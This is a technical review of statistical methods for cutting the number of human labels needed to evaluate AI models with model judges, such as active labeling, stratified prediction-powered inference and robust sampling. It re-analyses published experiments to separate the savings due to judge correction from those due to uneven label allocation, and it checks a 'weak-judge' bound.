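Researchers usually test active labeling on datasets that humans have already labeled in full. They hide the labels, let a method request some of them, and compare its estimate with the average of all the labels. They repeat this hundreds or thousands of times with new random draws to measure how much the estimates vary and how often the confidence intervals contain the true value.

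The widths of the confidence intervals give τ, because an interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. If an interval is 20% narrower than one from a plain sample of the same size, τ is 1/0.8², or about 1.56.

The total τ measured this way is the τ from uniform labeling multiplied by the extra factor from active labeling. If these are 2 and 1.5, the total τ is 3, which saves 67% of the labels, but only the factor of 1.5 comes from choosing which items to label.

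Separating the two parts also helps check whether the judge was weak, even when a study doesn't report how often the judge agreed with the humans. If τ under uniform labeling is clearly above 2, the two-fold bound implies that the judge was not weak. If τ is lower, the judge may or may not have been weak.

### Surveys, incomes and proteins

Zrnic and Candès report saving over 80% of labels. One of their datasets is a Pew Research Center survey conducted after the 2020 US presidential election. They used it to estimate the share of people who approved of Joe Biden's political messaging and the share who approved of Donald Trump's. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on half of the data to predict each person's answer from age, gender, education, political affiliation and similar facts. They hid the answers in the other half and mostly requested those for which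 XGBoost's predicted probability was close to 0.5. Here XGBoost is the judge, a person's answer is the human label, and the approval rate replaces b.

For Biden, active labeling needed less than 15% as many labels as a plain sample, and about 75% as many as uniform labeling with the same predictions. Uniform labeling must therefore have needed about 20% as many as a plain sample, which gives a τ of about 5. Active labeling raised τ by a factor of 1.33, to about 6.7. For Trump, active labeling needed less than 30% as many labels as a plain sample, and again about 75% as many as uniform labeling, so τ was about 2.5 with uniform labeling and 3.3 with active labeling.

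Both uniform values are above 2, so the weak-judge condition wasn't met. For Biden, uniform labeling alone would have saved about 80% of the labels. XGBoost must have predicted people's answers better than always guessing the more common answer, which is unsurprising because political affiliation strongly predicts how people view a candidate. The survey therefore doesn't show that active labeling can beat the two-fold bound with a weak judge.

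The savings also don't count the labels in the half of the data used to train XGBoost. A polling company may have such labels from earlier surveys, but the developers of a new AI model seldom have thousands of expert labels for its answers.

The gain from active labeling was much larger in census data from California. Zrnic and Candès estimated how income changes with age, after controlling for sex. One XGBoost model predicted each person's income, and another predicted the size of the first model's error. Active labeling needed about 80% fewer labels than a plain sample and over 60% fewer than uniform labeling. The extra factor was therefore at least 2.5, and τ under uniform labeling was at most about 2.

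Income suits active labeling better than a right-or-wrong label does, because errors in predicted income can be enormous for a few people and small for most, whereas the standard deviation of a 0/1 label is never more than 0.5. The labeling rule also accounted for how strongly each person's age and sex affected the estimate. The weak-judge condition doesn't apply here because the target isn't the share of right answers.

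The third dataset uses predictions from AlphaFold, an AI model of protein structure, to choose which structures to measure in experiments. The measurements were used to estimate the odds ratio between having a disordered region and carrying a phosphate group, a common chemical modification. Active labeling saved over 75% of the labels compared with a plain sample and 20–25% compared with uniform labeling, which puts τ under uniform labeling at about 3. AlphaFold can't have been a weak judge for both the modified and the unmodified proteins, because τ would then have been at most 2.

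### When the predictor has little training data

Zrnic and Candès repeated the survey experiment with an XGBoost model trained on only 10 people. Active labeling now did worse than uniform labeling with the same predictions. When they retrained the model after every 100 new answers, active labeling for Biden needed about 40% fewer labels than active labeling without retraining, and about 30% fewer than uniform labeling with the original model. These figures imply that active labeling without retraining needed about 17% more labels than uniform labeling. The figures for Trump, 45% and 35%, imply 18% more.

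The 30% saving combines the effects of a better predictor and uneven labeling, because the uniform baseline kept the poor predictor. A fairer test of active labeling would retrain the predictor for the uniform baseline too.

### Stratified prediction-powered inference

Fisch and colleagues ran replays that are closer to the evaluation of language models. They sorted the items into ten equal-sized strata by the judge's score, corrected the judge separately in each stratum, and compared proportional quotas with quotas based on the judge's confidence. They used three datasets:

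- Seahorse contains 2,727 summaries by a 13-billion-parameter language model. People had marked whether the source document supported each summary, and the judge was a model trained to predict such ratings.
- AttributedQA, which Liu and colleagues also used, supplied 1,000 answers with human labels. The judge was an 11-billion-parameter model trained to decide whether one text supports another.
- Galaxy contains 16,743 images of galaxies. The target was the share of spirals, and the judge was an image classifier.

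Where stratification helped most, it reduced interval width by 20% on Seahorse, 30% on AttributedQA, and 35% on Galaxy, compared with 10%, 20%, and 25% for tuned prediction-powered inference with uniform labeling. The savings factor τ rose from 1.23 to 1.56 on Seahorse, from 1.56 to 2.04 on AttributedQA, and from 1.78 to 2.37 on Galaxy.

The extra factor is therefore about 1.3 in each dataset. Uneven quotas explain only part of it, since stratification can help even with proportional quotas. On Galaxy, Fisch and colleagues attribute about ten percentage points of the reduction in width to the confidence-based quotas, which would account for the whole gain over unstratified labeling. They describe the quotas' effect on Seahorse and AttributedQA as weaker but still clear.

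They also report that 300 labels on Seahorse gave about the same precision as 600 labels in a plain sample, which is a τ of 2. For the same number of labels, this corresponds to an interval 29% narrower than a plain sample's. That is more than the 20% above, so the saving on Seahorse seems to depend on the number of labels.

The published savings aren't enough to tell whether these judges were weak, but the tighter limit of 2b narrows the possibilities. A weak judge could reach a τ of 1.56 under uniform labeling on AttributedQA only if the system was right on at least 78% or at most 22% of the questions. On Seahorse, the corresponding limits are 62% and 38%. Anyone with the fully labeled data could check the system's accuracy against these limits in minutes.

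Fisch and colleagues also tested a general-purpose judge not trained for the task. They estimated how often people preferred GPT-4 to Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two models. Gemini Ultra judged each comparison ten times, and they used the average of its verdicts as both score and confidence. Stratification helped, but the confidence-based quotas became too lopsided and less effective as the number of labels grew, because the judge's confidence was poorly calibrated. For example, ten identical verdicts average exactly 0 or 1, which suggests no uncertainty.

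### Three things that determine the gain

Angelopoulos and colleagues set a budget for the whole evaluation, covering both the judge's scores and the labels. They find that success depends on the judge's average error, the variance of the labels, and how much the judge's error varies from item to item.

If the judge's mean squared error is close to the variance of the labels, its scores add almost nothing under uniform labeling. How much active labeling can add depends on how much the judge's error varies, which their simulations confirmed for both normally distributed ratings and 0/1 labels. The error can vary less with 0/1 labels, because a judge that is accurate on average can't also have errors that vary much.

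The cost of the judge's scores sets the best share of items to label. Under uniform labeling this share is

√[ (cost of a score / cost of a label) × MSE / (Var(label) − MSE) ],

where MSE is the judge's mean squared error. In the running case with recalibrated verdicts, MSE is 0.132 and the variance of the labels is 0.16. If a score costs a hundredth as much as a label, experts should label about 22% of the answers that the judge scores. Scoring many more answers isn't worth the money, because this judge's scores carry so little information. The design saves 10% of the total cost, whereas the same judge would save 18% of the labels if its scores were free and unlimited.

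In their main test on real data, Angelopoulos and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with Claude 2.1 on 1,073 Chatbot Arena comparisons. The expensive label was the majority of ten votes by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and no human labels were used. The cheap judge was Gemma 3 4B, a small model trained to predict Gemini's votes on comparisons between other models. The settings for the labeling rule also came from those other comparisons.

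For a typical error of five percentage points, active labeling cost about 60% less than buying only expensive labels. It improved only slightly on uniform labeling, so most of the saving came from the correction. If active labeling raised precision by less than a quarter, τ under uniform labeling was above 2, so the weak-judge condition failed.

There are two more reasons to be cautious about the 60% figure. A five-point error is large, since a plain sample of at most 100 labels would achieve it. The judge can also predict a majority of ten votes more closely than a single human label, because the majority is less noisy.

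To create a case that favored active labeling, Angelopoulos and colleagues kept only the quarter of comparisons where Gemma was least certain and the quarter where it was most certain. As expected, this increased active labeling's advantage over uniform labeling, and the total saving was about 50%. But evaluators who want an average over all comparisons can't discard the middle half.

They also tested the method on AttributedQA, using the same kind of system and judge as Fisch and colleagues. Active labeling was only slightly better than uniform labeling. This suggests that much of the factor of 1.3 that stratification achieved there came from correcting each score range separately rather than from moving labels between ranges.

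In this test, the first 200 labels were used to estimate the settings and recalibrate the judge, which reduced the overall benefit. For example, if evaluators collect 200 plain labels and then 100 more with a τ of 2.5, the 300 labels are worth 200 + 250 = 450 plain labels, so the overall τ is only 1.5.

### Asking a language model how confident it is

Evaluators can also ask a language model to state its confidence, which requires no access to its internal probabilities. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) collected annotations and stated confidences from GPT-4o and found that the confidences can help choose which texts humans should annotate.

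Li and colleagues used the same data in three replays. They estimated the share of news articles with a right-wing leaning, the share of headlines with misinformation, and the effect of hedging phrases on how polite a request seems. Each text's chance of getting a human label was proportional to 1 minus GPT-4o's stated confidence.

This rule often produced wide intervals. Its weakness is that small differences in high confidence cause large differences in the chance of being labeled. A text with a stated confidence of 90% is ten times as likely to be labeled as one at 99%. If the judge's true error rates on such texts are 10% and 5%, the best rule for 0/1 verdicts would make the first text only √2, or about 1.4, times as likely to be labeled as the second.

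Li and colleagues compare their method's precision with that of uniform labeling using the same predictions, so their results concern only the second step of the saving. The results don't show how much the correction saved or whether GPT-4o met the weak-judge condition.

### Blending active and uniform labeling

To prevent such failures, Li and colleagues developed *robust sampling*, which blends the active rule with uniform labeling. They label some items at the start and use them to estimate how the judge's squared error varies. They then calculate the variance each blend would give and use the blend with the lowest. If they can estimate the best blend accurately, then in large samples the resulting estimate is at least as precise as with either active or uniform labeling alone.

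The method becomes circular when the active rule chooses items in proportion to their estimated errors. The rule is optimal according to those same estimates, so the calculated blend never includes any uniform labeling. Li and colleagues solve this by assuming that the estimates may be wrong, up to a set limit, and planning for the worst case. The worst case is a large hidden error on an item that is very unlikely to be labeled, so guarding against it moves the blend toward uniform labeling. They choose the limit by cross-validation, which tests different values on held-out data.

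In the Pew survey, ordinary active labeling had a much higher variance than uniform labeling when few initial labels were available to estimate the errors. Robust sampling, which blends the two methods, was no worse than either at any number of initial labels. It stayed close to uniform labeling at first and moved toward active labeling as the error estimates improved. The results for the census data were similar, and in the three text tasks robust sampling was essentially never worse than uniform labeling.

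The blending method also matters. A linear blend averages the two labeling probabilities, while a geometric blend multiplies powers of them. If one verdict has a 2% chance of being wrong and another has a 50% chance, a rule proportional to these chances is 25 times as likely to label the second. The halfway geometric blend reduces this ratio to √25, or 5, which is the best ratio for 0/1 verdicts. This may help explain why the geometric blend did best in the Pew survey.

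However, a geometric blend doesn't help items whose chance of being labeled is exactly zero. If the rule bases that chance on 1 minus the model's stated confidence, an item with 100% confidence stays at zero unless the blend becomes fully uniform. With a linear blend, any uniform weight raises the chance above zero.

### Why the best weight on uncertainty can be small

Sfyraki and Wang (2026) found the narrowest intervals when uncertainty had little weight in the labeling rule. The variance formula predicts this result for many judges, even though it may at first seem to contradict the idea of active labeling.

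The next table uses the running case with confidence scores. The judge assigns a 2% chance of being wrong to its confident passes, 27% to its other passes, and 50% to its fails. The labeling rule linearly blends uniform labeling with labeling in proportion to these chances. In the middle column, the chances are accurate. In the last column, 12% of the confident passes are wrong, although the judge still assigns them 2%. The pool is very large, and the estimate uses the true average label in each group.

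| Weight on uncertainty | τ, accurate confidence | τ, overconfident judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (uniform) | 1.32 | 1.14 |
| 20% | 1.51 | 1.18 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 1.08 |
| 80% | 1.56 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.32 |

Putting full weight on uncertainty saves no labels even when the judge's confidence is accurate, as the earlier comparison of quotas showed. With the overconfident judge, the best weight is only about 20%, and the gain over uniform labeling is about 4%. The items this judge confidently passes make up half of the pool and contain many hidden errors, so they need nearly as many labels as uniform labeling would give them.

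Apart from any effect on the average variance, small weights can also help when confidence intervals must be valid at every sample size, not just in large samples. Such intervals must allow for the largest amount by which a single label could move the estimate, which grows as the smallest labeling chance shrinks. Zrnic and Candès use these intervals in one experiment and rely on a share of uniform labeling to keep that amount bounded.

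A small best weight suggests that the judge's uncertainty is unreliable, that the rule responds to it too strongly, or that all the items are about equally hard to predict. The uncertainty may still be useful.

### Learning the labeling rule

*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* introduces a method that learns a smooth curve instead of only choosing a blend. The curve converts each item's uncertainty score into the probability that a human labels the item. It can be steep at low uncertainty and flat at high uncertainty, or the reverse. OPAL estimates the variance that each curve would produce and picks the one with the lowest estimated variance within the labeling budget. The problem is convex, so a computer can find the best curve without getting stuck on a worse one.

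One test used chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public dataset, to compare the odds of an enlarged heart in patients above and below the age of 40. An existing AI model supplied the predictions, and the labeling budget covered 10–20% of the images. Over 500 repetitions at each budget, OPAL gave more precise estimates than labels alone, uniform correction, or labeling in proportion to uncertainty. A plain sample would have needed nearly three times as many labels to match OPAL's precision, so OPAL saved about two thirds of the labels.

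This result is hard to transfer to model accuracy because the target is a comparison of two groups. Suppose patients under 40 are a fifth of the pool and both groups have the same rate of enlarged hearts. A uniform sample puts four fifths of the labels on older patients, but the best design without a judge splits the labels equally between the groups. The equal split alone gives the same precision as a uniform sample with 1.56 times as many labels. OPAL accounts for group sizes as well as uncertainty, so part of its gain may come from balancing the groups. A total τ of nearly 3 also doesn't show whether the judge was weak, unless τ under uniform labeling was above 2.

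*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann et al., 2025) compares strategies for choosing which texts humans annotate, but it measures how often social-science studies reach wrong conclusions, such as finding a difference between two groups of texts that doesn't exist, and not how well model scores are estimated. This error rate can't be converted into a savings factor, because the effect of added precision depends on the size of the true difference. Doubling the precision of an estimate matters a great deal if the true difference is two standard errors from zero, but hardly at all if it is ten.

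### The savings in two steps

The table below separates the effect of correcting the judge from the effect of placing labels unevenly. The values for Zrnic and Candès are calculated from rounded percentages. The values for Fisch and colleagues use the largest improvements in interval width, and the extra factor there includes the benefit of stratification. No row combines a judge known to be weak with a total τ above 2.

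| Study and target | τ, uniform correction | Extra factor | Total τ | Saving | Weak-judge condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zrnic and Candès, Biden approval | about 5 | 1.33 | over 6.7 | over 85% | Failed |
| Zrnic and Candès, Trump approval | about 2.5 | 1.33 | over 3.3 | over 70% | Failed |
| Zrnic and Candès, age and income | at most about 2 | at least 2.5 | about 5 | about 80% | Does not apply |
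| Zrnic and Candès, proteins | about 3 | 1.25–1.33 | over 4 | over 75% | Failed in at least one group |
| Fisch and colleagues, Seahorse | 1.23 | 1.27 | 1.56 (about 2 with 300 labels) | 36% (about 50%) | Unknown |
| Fisch and colleagues, AttributedQA | 1.56 | 1.31 | 2.04 | 51% | Unknown |
| Fisch and colleagues, Galaxy | 1.78 | 1.33 | 2.37 | 58% | Unknown |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | Most of the total | Small | about 2.5, by cost | about 60% of cost | Probably failed |
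| Angelopoulos and colleagues, easiest and hardest comparisons | Not separated | Larger | about 2, by cost | about 50% of cost | Unknown |
| Li and colleagues, text tasks | Not reported | Blend essentially never below 1 | Not reported | Not reported | Unknown |
| OPAL, chest X-rays | Not separated | Not separated | nearly 3 | about two thirds | Unknown |

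## A matched comparison of stratification, allocation and correction

Most of the replays so far compare a complete method with a plain sample, or with uniform labeling inside the same method. Liu and colleagues instead changed one step at a time. The methods in each comparison used the same judge scores and label budget, so a difference in error can be traced to the step that changed. Their results and the published human ratings of the same systems together also show whether the judge was weak.

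### Data and reference method

Three of Liu and colleagues' datasets record which of two chatbot responses people preferred: AlpacaFarm (648 pairs), Chatbot Arena (2,870) and HelpSteer3 (2,017). Two mid-sized language models, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and Qwen3.8-27B, judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged each model's two scores. They estimated the average preference in each dataset and one difference between two groups of Arena comparisons. Estimating these four targets with each judge gives eight preference configurations.

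The fourth dataset is AttributedQA, which Google researchers released with *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022). It contains human ratings of 19 question-answering systems on the same 1,000 questions. Each system returned an answer and a Wikipedia passage meant to support it. Five trained raters checked whether the passage fully supported the answer, and their majority vote is the human label. The judge, AutoAIS, gives each answer a score from 0 to 1. It is a text-support model like the one in the replay by Fisch and colleagues.

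The main budget was a quarter of the pool, or 250 labels for each AttributedQA system. The reference method sorts the items by judge score into ten equal strata, samples from each stratum in proportion to its size, and averages the human labels, weighting each stratum by its size. In the preference data, it does this separately within each type of task or opponent. The method uses the judge's scores only to form the strata, not to calculate the estimate, so it needs no pilot and no fitted weight λ.

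Even this simple use of the scores reduces error. Without score strata, the squared error was 1.07 to 1.62 times as large on the preference data and 1.48 to 2.96 times as large on AttributedQA. The advantage disappeared when Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores at random, so it came from the information in the scores.

### Why correction adds little after stratification

Liu and colleagues next used the judge's scores to correct the human average within each stratum. To find the most that a linear correction could achieve, they calculated the best weight for each stratum from all the human labels, which real evaluators would not have. The correction reduced squared error by only another 1.00–5.27%.

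The gain is small because stratification and correction use the same information. If a plain sample happens to include too many high-scoring answers, a correction lowers the estimate to compensate. With ten strata, each tenth of the score range supplies a fixed number of labels, so this imbalance can't arise between strata. The correction can only adjust for imbalances within a stratum, where the scores are usually similar.

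The preference data show how closely the two steps overlap:

| Use of the scores | Change in squared error, eight preference configurations |
|---|---|
| Linear calibration, no score strata | 5.5% to 38.4% lower than with no use of scores |
| Ten score strata, no correction | 6.6% to 38.3% lower than with no use of scores |
| Linear calibration added to ten strata | 0.8% lower to 0.5% higher than with strata alone |

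Calibration curves that could bend did no better once the strata were in place.

In practice, evaluators also have to estimate the weights from a few labels. Fitting a separate weight in every stratum raised squared error by 3.2–8.9% on the preference data. Using one shared weight for each group of tasks or opponents didn't reduce the error either, but it raised it by at most 1%.

Using more strata can increase the error. With 100 labels on HelpSteer3, dividing each of the four task groups into ten strata gave 40 strata, and with Qwen's scores 30 of them got only two labels each. Five strata per group gave a slightly lower error.

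### Uneven quotas and the two extreme cases

Liu and colleagues then kept the strata and the estimate fixed and changed only the quotas. They set the new quotas by Neyman allocation, taking the judge's probabilities at face value to predict the spread in each stratum.

These quotas lowered the squared error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems compared with proportional quotas. The changes ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase, and the way the systems at these two extremes work explains the difference.

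The largest reduction was for RTR-2, a "retrieve-then-read" system that finds passages by matching words and answers from only the top one. People accepted 26.0% of its answers, the lowest rate among the 19 systems, so the identical labels in its five lowest-scoring strata were almost certainly all rejections. Proportional quotas use half the labels on these 500 answers, and those labels add no information.

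The earlier formula for certified answers also applies here, with "right" and "wrong" swapped. If a model is wrong 74% of the time and a judge certifies half of all its answers as wrong, τ is 0.74/(0.74 − 0.50), about 3.1, even if the judge provides no information about the other half.

The largest increase was for Post + reranking. In this system, the language model PaLM first answers the question. The system then retrieves 50 passages and cites the one with the highest score from AutoAIS, the judge. AutoAIS therefore grades evidence that was chosen using its own scores. Picking the highest of 50 scores favors passages that AutoAIS overrates, which would explain why 23% of the answers in the top stratum were wrong.

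The error rose by 71.7 percentage points. Based on the published spread of the labels in that stratum, its reduced quota alone accounts for about 66 of those points.

The only other large increase, 51.3%, was for RTR + reranking, the second system that uses AutoAIS to choose its evidence. The largest increase among the remaining 17 systems was 9.2%. Bohnet and colleagues had seen a sign of this problem in 2022. AutoAIS scores had a correlation of 0.96 with human ratings across systems, but the two reranked systems got lower human ratings than that trend predicted. They recommend against using the same judge both inside a system and to grade it. Uncertainty-guided labeling is likely to have the same problem when developers use a judge to select answers, or to train the system that produces them, and then use it to grade those answers.

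The earlier test with sharpened and softened confidence supports this explanation but doesn't isolate the cause. Softening also moved the quotas closer to proportional in 25 of the 27 configurations, and in one preference configuration the error fell even though the softened scores matched the human averages less well. Some of the benefit may come from more proportional quotas rather than more accurate confidence.

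### Item-level methods against the same reference

Liu and colleagues also tested item-level active labeling and robust sampling. They took their active labeling code from GLIDE, an open-source library. glide-py's *Uncertainty scores available* describes a sampler that amounts to Neyman's rule for single items.

With a budget of 250 labels, active labeling had a lower squared error than the reference for seven of the 19 AttributedQA systems, and robust sampling did for four. However, robust sampling beat its own uniform version for every system except Post + reranking.

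These results differ because the uniform version is much easier to beat. It uses the raw AutoAIS scores at full weight and has no strata. For a system called LLM-as-retriever, robust sampling had 15% less error than the uniform version but 2.5% more than the reference. Reporting only the first figure would make robust sampling look clearly useful, although simple strata with the same scores did slightly better.

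On the preference data, robust sampling never beat the reference. Active labeling beat it only on HelpSteer3 with Qwen's scores, by 1%, or by 5% after adjusting for unused labels. Robust sampling targeted an average of 250 labels and exceeded 250 in about 48% of runs, while active labeling was capped at 250 and used about 245. Adjusting for the labels actually used did not change the counts of seven and four.

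Quotas learned from a pilot that used a fifth of the budget gave a higher error than score-based quotas for all 19 systems, though averaging the two sets of quotas lowered the error for 17. With the averaged quotas, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88–94% of the time. At 250 labels per system, uneven quotas identified the best of the 19 systems in 97.2% of replays, compared with 99.1% for proportional quotas. This was partly because uneven quotas had increased the error for the best system, RTR + reranking.

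### From error ratios to labels saved

The combined gain from strata and uneven quotas is the squared error without score strata divided by the squared error with uneven quotas. Calculated from the published ratios, this gain ranges from 1.07 to 1.75 on the preference data and from 0.97 to 5.4 on AttributedQA.

These ratios overstate the labels saved, because Liu and colleagues label a quarter of a fixed pool and estimate that pool's average. A plain sample of n items from a pool of N has a squared error proportional to 1/n − 1/N, which falls to zero once every item has a label. Doubling a plain sample from 250 to 500 of 1,000 items divides this error by three rather than two, so at this budget a method has to reach an error ratio of 3 to save half the labels.

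| Configuration | Error ratio, proportional strata | Error ratio, uneven quotas | Labels saved with uneven quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena average, Mistral | 1.07 | 1.07 | 5% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen | 1.40 | 1.37 | 20% |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen | 1.62 | 1.75 | 32% |
| Post + reranking | 1.67 | 0.97 | −2% |
| RTR + reranking | 1.48 | 0.98 | −2% |
| RTR-10 | 1.74 | 1.83 | 34% |
| RTR-11 | 2.57 | 2.85 | 49% |
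| Post-5 | 2.81 | 4.08 | 57% |
| Post-7 | 2.96 | 4.40 | 58% |
| RTR-2 | 2.74 | 5.43 | 61% |

For RTR-2, 250 labels with uneven quotas were as precise as about 644 plain labels, a saving of 61%. Only RTR-2, Post-7 and Post-5 saved more than half the labels at this budget.

Savings are larger when the evaluators label a smaller share of the pool. With 50 labels per system, uneven quotas saved about 70% of labels for RTR-2 and 71% for Post-7, while proportional quotas saved 60% and 63%. With each type of quota, 11 of the 19 systems saved more than half at this budget. Most of the large savings on AttributedQA therefore don't depend on uneven quotas.

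### Whether the judge was weak

We can check the weak-judge condition directly using the results with proportional quotas. When the same share of items is labeled in every stratum, the effect of the limited pool cancels out of the error ratio, so the ratio equals the τ for a very large pool. With a weak judge, this τ can't exceed the uniform limit, which is 2b, or 2(1 − b) when b is below one half.

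Bohnet and colleagues report the share of answers that people accepted for each system, which is b:

| System | b | Highest τ with a weak judge, proportional quotas | Measured τ, proportional quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTR-2 | 26.0% | 1.48 | 2.74 |
| Post-7 | 47.4% | 1.05 | 2.96 |
| Post + reranking | 59.0% | 1.18 | 1.67 |
| RTR-10 | 65.5% | 1.31 | 1.74 |
| RTR + reranking | 71.4% | 1.43 | 1.48 |

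The measured value is above the limit for all 19 systems, including those not in the table, so AutoAIS did not meet the weak-judge condition for any of them. Its soft agreement, calculated as 1 − 2b(1 − b)/τ, is 86% for RTR-2, where a weak judge could have at most 74%. The large savings do not contradict the bound, because the bound applies only to weak judges.

AutoAIS probably did well because its task was easier than the task of the systems it graded. They had to find an answer and a supporting passage, while AutoAIS only had to compare the two. Dorner and colleagues foresaw this kind of exception.

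RTR + reranking is the closest case to a weak judge. AutoAIS's soft agreement was about 72.4%, one point above the system's 71.4% accuracy, and with 1,000 questions that gap could be chance. At that accuracy, uneven labeling with a weak judge can reach a τ of at most 2.5, so a τ above 2 was possible in theory. But the uneven quotas actually used did slightly worse than ignoring AutoAIS's scores, because they relied on those scores, which were overconfident.

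AttributedQA could not have shown a weak judge saving more than half the labels on any of the other systems. Seventeen of the 19 systems have an accuracy between one third and two thirds, and in that range a weak judge cannot save that many labels, however they are allocated. RTR-2 is outside this range, but its judge was clearly strong.

The previous section left open whether the judge in the AttributedQA replay by Fisch and colleagues was weak. It could be weak only if the system's accuracy was at least 78% or at most 22%. All 19 systems that humans rated were between 26.0% and 71.4% accurate, so this judge wasn't weak either.

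The preference results can't test the theorem in the same way, because the theorem requires every human label to be 1 or 0. In Arena and HelpSteer3, a tie counts as ½, and an AlpacaFarm label is the average of several votes, usually four.

These results still matter because they come from general-purpose language models judging other models' responses. The gains were modest. Compared with proportional quotas, the best possible quotas would have reduced squared error by 1.0–3.3% on AlpacaFarm and Arena, and by 7.5% with one judge and 11.1% with the other on HelpSteer3. After removing the effect of the limited pool, 1 + CV² is only about 1.01 to 1.09. In the best case, HelpSteer3 with Qwen's scores, perfect quotas would give a τ of about 1.62 × 1.09, or 1.77, which saves 43% of the labels. Even that may be optimistic for ordinary evaluations, since the released HelpSteer3 data excludes items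 with high disagreement between annotators.
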